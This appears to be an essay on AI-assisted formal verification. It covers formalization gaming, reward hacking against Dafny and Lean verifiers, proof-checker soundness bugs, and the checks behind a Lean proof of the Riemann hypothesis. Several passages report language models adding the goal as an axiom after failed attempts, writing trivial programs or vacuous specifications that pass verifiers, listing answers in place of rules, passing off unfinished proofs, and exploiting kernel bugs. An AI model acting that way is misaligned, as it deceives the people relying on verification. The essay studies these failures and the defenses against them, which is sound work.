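When a theorem contains an extra hypothesis, a reviewer can't tell from the text whether the language model misread the prose or added the hypothesis after failing to find a proof without it. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, classify errors by their effect, so they don't have to guess why the model made them. They define formalization gaming as an unfaithful encoding whose errors allow a proof to succeed when a faithful encoding would have failed.

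Omitting "a ≤ b" from the extreme value theorem is therefore an ordinary mistranslation, because it makes the statement false, so it can't be proved. Adding the theorem's conclusion as an axiom is gaming if the prover couldn't have proved the theorem without it, regardless of why it was added. The definition depends on what would have happened with a faithful encoding, which is hard to observe. If the prover is strong enough to have proved the correctly stated theorem, the version with swapped quantifiers is unfaithful but isn't gaming.

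### Logic problems in one pass and in two

Kim and colleagues gave 303 short logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Each problem lists premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The language model had to invent all the predicates and write the premises as Lean axioms. It could then show that the conclusion was true by proving it, or false by proving its negation. The researchers ran each condition three times and allowed the model up to three attempts, with Lean's error messages as feedback.

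In the one-pass version, the language model wrote the encoding and the proof together. The researchers used three prompts:

- The first let it choose the answer.
- The second told it which answer to prove, but allowed it to report failure. Each problem ran twice, once in each direction.
- The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of reporting failure.

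When the language models had a free choice, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct. Under the other two prompts, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases, which is reasonable because at least half of the requests were for proofs that shouldn't exist. On the larger problem set, they proved 7 to 11 of the 203 problems in both directions, depending on the language model and prompt. Most of these problems had faulty premises, such as one that James works in the lab and another that he doesn't. Without the faulty problems, the count was zero to four.

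The hint may have led to more unfaithful encodings. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the encodings behind 124 wrong answers. It judged 17 of 49 unfaithful with the hint and 12 of 75 without it. But only 2 of these 29 unfaithful encodings assumed the conclusion. The most common fault was adding a piece of common knowledge.

Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming in one pass. This is good evidence against frequent, blatant gaming, but much weaker evidence about subtle cases, because an invented premise that leads to the right answer produces neither a wrong answer nor proofs in both directions. They also sampled correct answers, but when they checked 50 classifications by hand, they found 6 errors that Claude had missed.

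In the two-stage version, the first call produced the axioms and a theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof. The second call received this file and the original text, and had to supply the proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. Only an instruction in the prompt prohibited such changes, and a program compared the two files afterwards. The table covers the larger problem set, with 609 runs per column.

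| | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepted the final file | 98% | 82% | 95% | 86% |
| Wrong "true" or "false" answers | 21 | 111 | 20 | 72 |
| Runs with axioms added in stage two | – | 73 | – | 0 |

Across both problem sets, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. The researchers set aside two cases with faulty premises and analysed the other 105. In 59 of them, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. It was common knowledge in another 17 and an invented fact in 13, and in 12 it created a contradiction, from which any claim follows. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some of the runs, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, against 1.31 for the runs without them. This suggests that GPT-5 tended to add axioms after an attempt to prove the conclusion without them had failed.

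The set-up probably encouraged this. The first call had to write the theorem before anyone knew whether it was true, and the labels for 131 of the 203 problems were "false" or "uncertain". For most problems, then, the second call received a theorem that a faithful encoding couldn't prove. It could still answer "uncertain", but the prompt called for a valid proof, the only example was a successful one, and it had no way to send the encoding back.

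### The medals in Tokyo

In Case 177, one premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A human reader connects the two at once. Lean needs an extra rule, which says that a country that won the most medals at a place p also won the most at any event e held there:

heldIn(e, p) ∧ wonAt(c, p) → wonAt(c, e)

The premises don't state this rule, and it isn't strictly true, because Tokyo has hosted the summer Olympics twice.

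GPT-5's encoding used separate predicates for the place and the event. The premise became "WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo" and the goal became "WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics". The second stage couldn't derive the goal from the premise, so it added the goal as an axiom instead of adding the missing rule. Lean accepted the file, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain" and acknowledged that the added axiom wasn't legitimate.

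DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "wonMostMedals US lastOlympic", exactly as it wrote the goal. It noted in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. It then proved the theorem and answered "true", which matched the label. The comparison between stages detected nothing because the model had not changed the file, and the judge missed the problem.

Kim and colleagues count DeepSeek-R1's translation as unfaithful, but it is arguably what the sentence means in ordinary English. The more serious problem is that the translation already contains the only step that needed checking, so the proof no longer checks anything. DeepSeek-R1 made another error, this time in one pass, that is harder to defend. It turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge missed that too.

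### Training on a specification that someone else wrote

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 received no reward in these experiments for getting a proof accepted. In reinforcement learning, language models often do. A common method samples a group of attempts at the same task, scores each one with a verifier and calculates

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

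Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In a Dafny specification, a "requires" clause states what a program may assume about its input, and an "ensures" clause states what must be true of its output. In Tan's first experiment, the specification came with the task. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It received 0 if it did neither, or if it changed the specification or switched off the verifier.

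During training, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to a peak of 58.1%. Tan then looked at the programs the language model had written. In a task about packing cowbells, the program returned 0, which satisfied the only condition on the output, "result >= 0". In a task about the area of a farm, the file included a helper function that computed the answer, and the program called it. Both programs met their specifications, so the verifier's results were correct.

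Suppose a model makes a group of eight attempts at the cowbell task. One returns 0 and earns a reward of 1. The other seven try the real calculation, compile but fail to verify, and earn 0.1 each. The mean reward is about 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.30. The trivial program therefore has an advantage of about 2.6 and each serious attempt about −0.4, so training favors returning 0. The prompt also described the task in prose, but the reward didn't depend on that description.

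Tan examined the logged programs for only five tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the rise came from such shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each task for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source passed, which suggests that faulty tasks were common. On a filtered set drawn from several sources, the average reward peaked at 24.7% before falling to 9.7%. A later version gave the language model up to four attempts with the verifier's messages, and raised the share of programs that passed verification from 9.7% to 31.1%.

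*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage more directly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter language model against verifiers that accepted answers they should have rejected, while an exact verifier also scored every answer. In every replication run, this model scored lower on the exact verifier than one trained on the exact score.

The same effect appears when the language model has to write a logical rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". GPT-5 and some other language models trained with verifiable rewards sometimes listed the eastbound trains instead, or wrote a rule about particular cars that amounted to the same list. A checker that tests only the given trains accepts these answers. Helff and colleagues detected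 them by renaming all the trains and cars, because a real rule still works after the renaming but a list fails.

They also trained two copies of the same language model, one with each kind of checker. The copy trained with the ordinary checker increasingly produced answers that failed after renaming, while the other copy produced almost none. This is stronger evidence that the checker caused the behavior than a comparison between different companies' models would be.

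### Training a language model to write the specification

In Tan's experiment, the language model exploited a weak specification. The risk is greater when the model also writes the specification, because it can then create the weakness. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to add specifications to finished Dafny programs. The verifier checks that the specification permits everything the program can do, but not that it forbids anything else. The clause "ensures true" permits every output, so every program satisfies it. With "requires false", the specification covers no inputs.

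SpecRL therefore also tests specifications on outputs that the program can't produce. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 might come with the false outputs 3, 14 and 100. A specification that says only that the result is at least as large as every number rejects 3 but allows 14 and 100. Adding that the result must be in the list rules out all three. The reward is

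0.05 (readable output) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × share of false outputs rejected

Under this formula alone, "ensures true", which verifies but rejects nothing, would earn 0.50, while a careful specification that compiled but failed to verify would earn only 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to vacuous annotations such as "ensures true" and "requires false".

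Both parts of the reward were necessary. In tests with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, the model's specifications rejected 22% of the false outputs when it was trained with the full reward, and 19% when the false outputs were left out of the reward. Without the reward for verification, they rejected 29%, but fewer specifications verified than before any reinforcement learning. Even with the full method, the specifications from the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, rejected only 24% of the false outputs, up from 18% before this training.

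The method also measures specifications against the program rather than what the programmer intended, so if the program has a bug, a specification must describe the bug to get a perfect score.

Autoformalization gives a more extreme example. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, rewarded a small language model for writing Lean statements that type-checked. The model soon learned to write the same kind of statement for every problem, which always type-checked but never matched the problem. For a theorem about complex functions, it wrote one with no hypotheses and the conclusion "False". *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* (Sorg, 2025) also reports that this reward alone produces valid but vacuous statements.

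This isn't formalization gaming as Kim and colleagues define it, because nobody can prove "False" and trying to prove it would quickly expose the problem. Rewarding a model for provable statements would instead encourage statements that are too easy, as Cornish and colleagues suspect happened with the encoders that silently corrected mistakes.

FormaRL fixed the problem by also requiring a second language model to judge that the statement matched the prose. But a language model in training makes many attempts, and a judge has to reject every bad one. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges tested, rejected 79.7% of deliberately altered statements from undergraduate mathematics. If its errors are independent, it will reject all of eight bad attempts about 16% of the time (0.797⁸). On the same assumption, DeepSeek-V3, the judge used in most of the training, will reject all eight about 59% of the time.

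A manual check found no sign that the training had exploited the judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The judge scored the results about 12 percentage points too high, but it also overscored an encoder without this training by the same amount.

### Locks, separate roles and penalties

GPT-5's added axioms are the easiest of these problems to prevent, because a program can enforce a lock on the existing statements. The system in *FormaTheoria* (2026) computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of every existing Lean statement before a language model starts work, and rejects the output if any hash later differs. Comparing the source text would be unreliable because Lean code can change how Lean reads other code, so the system computes the hashes from the kernel's information.

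Adding an axiom doesn't change the fingerprints of existing statements, so the lock must also cover additions, as h1's SafeVerify does. The checks in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) forbid new axioms and imports, since an import can hide a changed definition. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the final file may use an axiom only if it is on an approved list.

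A ban on new axioms would have rejected a file in which GPT-5 assumed the conclusion. Neither the ban nor the fingerprints would have caught the error in DeepSeek-R1's translation of the medals premise, because it was there before anything was locked. A lock wouldn't have helped with the cowbell task either, because Tan's system already checked that the specification hadn't changed, and returning 0 didn't change it. Kim and colleagues' comparison between stages has the same limit, though it does show which axioms are new.

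If the theorem is locked, the prover also needs a way to reject it when it is false or badly written. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), an encoder that can't state a theorem faithfully reports why, and a controlling program can revise the definitions. Kim and colleagues' second stage had no such option, which may be one reason GPT-5 changed the file instead.

Separating the encoder from the prover removes one motive for writing an easy statement, but the encoder can still misunderstand the prose. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Agent*, have one agent write and review the main theorem, which then stays fixed while other agents prove it. They tested the encoding agent on 143 theorems from theoretical computer science:

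| Language model | Lean accepted | Judged faithful | Judged faithful with Claude Code instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97% | 57% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99% | 62% | 29% |

The specialized agent did much better than Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, when both ran the same language models. The two differ in several ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of separating the roles. The specialized agent still produced many statements that type-checked but didn't match the original theorem.

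GPT-6.1 Sol judged the statements and may have been too strict. In an audit of a different pair of language-model judges, *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found that people considered 16 of 74 rejected statements faithful. If the same share of the statements rejected here were faithful, and all the accepted ones were too, the true figures would be about 66% and 70%.

Penalties work only for tricks that a program can recognize. Tan's later experiments subtracted 0.5 for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier, but returning 0 does neither. Testing a specification against false outputs, as SpecRL does, catches more kinds of weakness because it checks what the specification permits, whatever its wording. Comparing a specification with a reference is less reliable when the reference is weak. In one SpecRL example, the reference for a search program required only that if the program reports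 finding an item, the item is there, so a program that always reports "not found" satisfies it.

### Whether this applies to current language models

The rates in these studies come from older language models. Kim and colleagues used an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and the older DeepSeek-R1, while Tan and the SpecRL researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 with at most 7 billion parameters. Current language models can prove much more, so on routine problems they should less often reach the point where GPT-5 began adding axioms.

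The effect of a weak reward is more likely to carry over to language models of other sizes, because the calculation that favors returning 0 is the same for all of them. More computation may make the effect worse. In Helff and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini produced no disguised or open lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and 84 at the highest. Of the 498 lists from all the language models, 458 came from the harder half of the tasks.

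Misreading also remains common in difficult subjects, as the results for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro show. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (September 2026) reports that agents still sometimes try to pass off unfinished proofs as complete.

Of all the results, I would be least willing to extend the absence of systematic gaming in one pass to newer systems, because it comes from short problems with at most three attempts each. GPT-5's additions tended to follow failed attempts, and an agent that works on an open conjecture for days may fail hundreds of times.

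## What must still be trusted after a proof is accepted

A prover that keeps failing can get a false theorem accepted without touching the statement or the axioms, if it finds a mistake in the program that checks the proof. Locks on the encoding do nothing against this. The trusted base is everything that has to be right for an accepted proof to mean what it seems to mean. For Lean it has five main parts:

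| Part | What could be wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | It differs from what the mathematician meant | Comparing it with a statement people have already reviewed |
| Definitions | A term in the statement has the wrong meaning | Reading them and proving known facts about them |
| Axioms | One is false, or is the theorem itself | Lean's list of the axioms each theorem uses |
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | Running other checkers |
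| Software that loads and runs the file | The kernel checks something other than what the reader sees | Checking an exported copy of the proof |

In the misstated conjectures described earlier, the first two parts failed. The other three can fail even when the whole statement is faithful.

The person or program writing a proof can also add to what must be trusted. Lean's kernel normally evaluates an expression by applying its definitions step by step, which is slow. An optional command instead compiles the expression to machine code and adds the result as an axiom, so the compiler must also be correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text-handling function for which the two methods gave different results. It uses that contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in code short enough for a screenshot, whereas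 Anthropic's genuine Lean proof took 13 million lines. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of axioms for the fake proof included an extra entry, but a reader who looked only at the blue check marks would have missed it.

Proofs about software require trust in even more, because the software has to run. An audit of a proved program, shared on Hacker News by bumbledraven (2026), found two bugs, neither in the proved code. One allowed a denial-of-service attack that the specification didn't cover. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs as they run. One commenter pointed out that the runtime is not the kernel, so a bug there doesn't mean the kernel accepted a bad proof.

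### Encodings that are also programs

A PDDL file can normally do nothing worse than describe the wrong problem. An encoding in Python is a full program, even if its only purpose is to pass constraints to OR-Tools. It can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs, with the permissions of whoever runs it. Before any solver starts, a manager who asks for a delivery plan may therefore run code that nobody has read. The program also doesn't have to call the solver, as the made-up answers in Wang and colleagues' tests showed.

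A Lean file can also contain code, such as new tactics, that Lean runs while it is still reading the file. This code runs in the same process as the kernel and shares its memory, so a malicious file can interfere with the check itself.

The Lean developers treat this as a known limit of the design. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a kernel bug that such a file could exploit to get any theorem accepted. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the bug gave attackers no new route, because malicious code in the same process already had "blunter" ways to succeed. A file that compiles without errors is therefore good evidence if its author is honest, but weaker evidence if the author is an unknown person or a language model that has spent days trying to get the file accepted.

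The developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be deceptive. Like h1's SafeVerify, it guards against changed statements and added axioms, and it has the kernel check an exported copy of the proof. Rute (2025) had argued on the Lean community's chat forum for a checker that would be safe to use on AI-generated proofs, proof bounties and gigantic libraries. He wanted the developers to treat any failure in that checker as seriously as a kernel bug.

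### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as a Lean library rather than a conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which is too long for anyone to check by reading.

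The theorem it had to prove was already in Mathlib, and is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

This says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a "trivial" zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on) nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it one. Excluding 1 saves the reader from checking whether that artificial value could affect the theorem.

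People wrote this statement. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe their project to build the theory of the zeta function and related functions in Mathlib. The paper appeared 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so the statement was public before the proof, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions from the same definitions, which would probably have been harder if the definitions were badly wrong. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics uses the same definition for its entry on the hypothesis.

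On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the proved statement was identical to Mathlib's definition and that two separate comparison tools were used to rule out a substitution. The five main theorems, including a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

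Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. He also tested whether the result could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps test the definitions, because a result about the wrong function would be unlikely to help prove those statements.

TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people built the library separately and obtained the same proof file. One of them used a machine with no network connection and, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file exactly. The file is an inert export, meaning that it contains the finished statements and proofs as data, without the tactics and other programs that produced them. A checker that reads it doesn't run any of the original code, so malicious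 code in the library couldn't tamper with the check.

Several checkers then examined the proof. Mint (2026), quoting the joint statement, names Lean's official kernel and two newer programs, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, also accepted the complete export. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, though five first needed a higher limit on the number of steps. By November 22 the official kernel had accepted each file separately but was still checking the complete export.

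Together, these checks cover every row of the table above and leave very little doubt, but they don't help anyone understand the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understands it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

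### Sixteen million lines from the Stacks Project

A second library of almost the same size, a formalization of the Stacks Project, requires much more trust in its definitions. The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents from the startup Axiom Math turned the work's roughly 7,654 pages of prose into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,000 lines per page.

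The agents wrote the Lean versions of definitions that mathematicians had written in prose. Axiom at first relied on one of its Lean experts to teach the agents a human sense of "taste", but its chief executive, Carina Hong, says they later picked this up by themselves. Mehta names nobody who compared the Lean definitions with the originals, though Axiom may well have had people do so. Until Axiom says who reviewed which definitions, readers can conclude from the kernel's approval only that the theorems follow from the definitions the agents wrote.

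This matters more for a reference library than for the Riemann proof, where few lines affect what the theorem means. An error in one of the library's basic definitions would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, including those in later proofs.

Hong told Mehta that she wanted definitions that don't "fight with each other". A library with thousands of connected theorems provides some evidence that its definitions are compatible, since incompatible ones would probably block a proof somewhere. But compatible definitions can still be wrong. If a definition is too strict, theorems about all objects that meet it become easier to prove, while theorems that say such objects exist become harder. How well the library tests a definition therefore depends on which theorems use it.

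Other projects are more open about this. ATLAS, a library of machine-formalized textbooks, still relies on language models to judge faithfulness, according to slides from Groupe Calcul (2026), a French scientific-computing network. The slides list this as a limitation and call for work with Lean experts on checking. In Tau Ceti, the AI-reviewed library, people direct and review the roadmaps, according to Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*. This puts people in charge of what the library should contain, but reviewing a roadmap does not check the library's definitions.

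### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. From 6, for example, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. The disproof was worthless because it relied on one bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

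According to the Lean developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" on July 28 and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and new releases followed. The flaw was a missing check in the program, not an error in the theory behind Lean. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's maintainer had fixed it about a week before the Lean report.

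Comparator would not have helped, because the flaw survived the export, but a current copy of nanoda would have caught the disproof. Lean's release note therefore advises anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both checkers. It also promises investment in more testing and more independent implementations.

It isn't clear how the two bugs came together in one file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the language model had seen the public report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that language models had become good enough to find the kernel bug. Hulin's discovery a few days earlier fits this explanation, and so does the evaluation bug that Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6.

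Lean's August release notes list five fixes for soundness bugs, including the two from July, and one for a possible soundness issue. Two of the five bugs had affected people who used comparator without another checker. Researchers also found seven bugs, with Claude's help, in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly known as Coq. Rocq's development began in the 1980s, and decades of careful use had not exposed these bugs.

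### Small kernels, second opinions and checkers with proofs

The oldest defense is to keep the kernel small. This still works well against ordinary mistakes, but even a small kernel can have bugs, and every proof depends on it.

Running a second, independent checker guards against many of those bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another. The protection depends on whether anyone is looking for bugs. If an honest but mistaken proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping past one checker, it has a 1 in 100 million chance of slipping past two independent ones.

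Suppose instead that a very capable prover searches for a way past the checkers, and that each checker has an exploitable bug on one day in five. Both checkers then have exploitable bugs on one day in 25, and on those days the prover may be able to combine them, as Kumar's file did. In this example, the second checker cuts the risk by a factor of 5, not 10,000.

Checkers can also share a bug. Lean4lean had the kernel bug behind the Collatz episode because its author had ported that part of the official code. In a later case, according to Lean, nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, even though it is an independent implementation. Lean4lean apparently did not have that flaw. Either one, used as the only second checker, would have missed one of the two bugs.

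The third defense is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly for this purpose and has proved parts of it correct, which exposed one soundness bug. Con-leche and con-ron have proofs that cover everything they accept.

These proofs have their own trusted base, which includes the definition of "incorrect proof" and the compiler that turns the checker into a working program. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system as strong as Lean can prove its own consistency, so a guarantee for all of Lean must rely on an assumption that Lean alone can't prove.

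The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, tests checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. These are its late-November results for the programs that took part in the Riemann check:

| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 | 150 | 34 minutes |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 | 40 minutes |
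| con-leche | 94 | 144 | 17 minutes |
| con-ron | 94 | 144 | 10 minutes |

Con-leche and con-ron declined to judge the three remaining invalid proofs, along with six valid ones, because they don't support every feature. Evidently, a checker can be proved correct without being slow. The Arena has 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, and 27 accepted no invalid proofs. The suite can only test for kinds of error that someone has already thought of, so a checker with a perfect score may still have other bugs.

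### SMT solvers, and one that a language model wrote

SMT solvers often have none of these defenses. A typical solver simplifies the formula, searches for a solution and reasons about arithmetic or arrays in one large program. If it returns "unsat" without a certificate, the user must trust the entire program. In a safety check that searches for violations, a faulty system would pass if the solver wrongly returned "unsat".

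A language model can now write the solver as well. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build an SMT solver. They wrote none of the code and inspected very little of it. The solver handles only equality and unspecified functions. For example, it can infer from a = b that f(a) = f(b). It calls CaDiCaL, an existing SAT solver, for the underlying search over true-or-false assignments.

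The solver nearly matched two established solvers on standard benchmark problems, solving 7,468 compared with 7,500 for Z3 and 7,494 for cvc5. At first it ignored "and", "or" and "not", and a later bug made it report "unsat" for formulas that had solutions. The language model fixed such bugs once it had an example of a wrong answer. To find examples, Janota and Olšák had the model write a program that generated random formulas and compared the solver's answers with those of a reference solver. This works only if there is a trusted solver to compare with, and only for the kinds of formula the program generates.

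The language model also devised a new simplification step. Some benchmark problems consist of a chain of choices, where the first offers two ways to show that x₁ = x₂, the second offers two ways to show that x₂ = x₃, and so on. A plain search tries all 2ⁿ combinations of n choices. The new step adds to the formula the equality that both options in each choice lead to, which makes the problem easy. Steps like this are powerful but risky because they change the problem inside the solver. A mistake would make the solver answer a different formula from the one in the encoding, even if the encoding was faithful.

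A certificate would catch a wrong "unsat" answer, but few of the proofs could be verified here. Janota and Olšák asked the solver for a Lean proof of each "unsat" result, and Lean verified 285 out of 4,169, or about 7%. Most of the others failed because Lean's automatic tactics couldn't complete a step or ran out of time. The researchers found no erroneous proofs, so there is no sign that the other answers were wrong, but those answers are supported only by testing.

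Even the 285 certified results still depend on the solver's export code being correct. Each Lean file states the original problem's assumptions as axioms and derives a contradiction from them. Lean can confirm the derivation, but the export code wrote the axioms. If that code mistranslated an assumption, Lean would have certified a contradiction in a different problem from the original.
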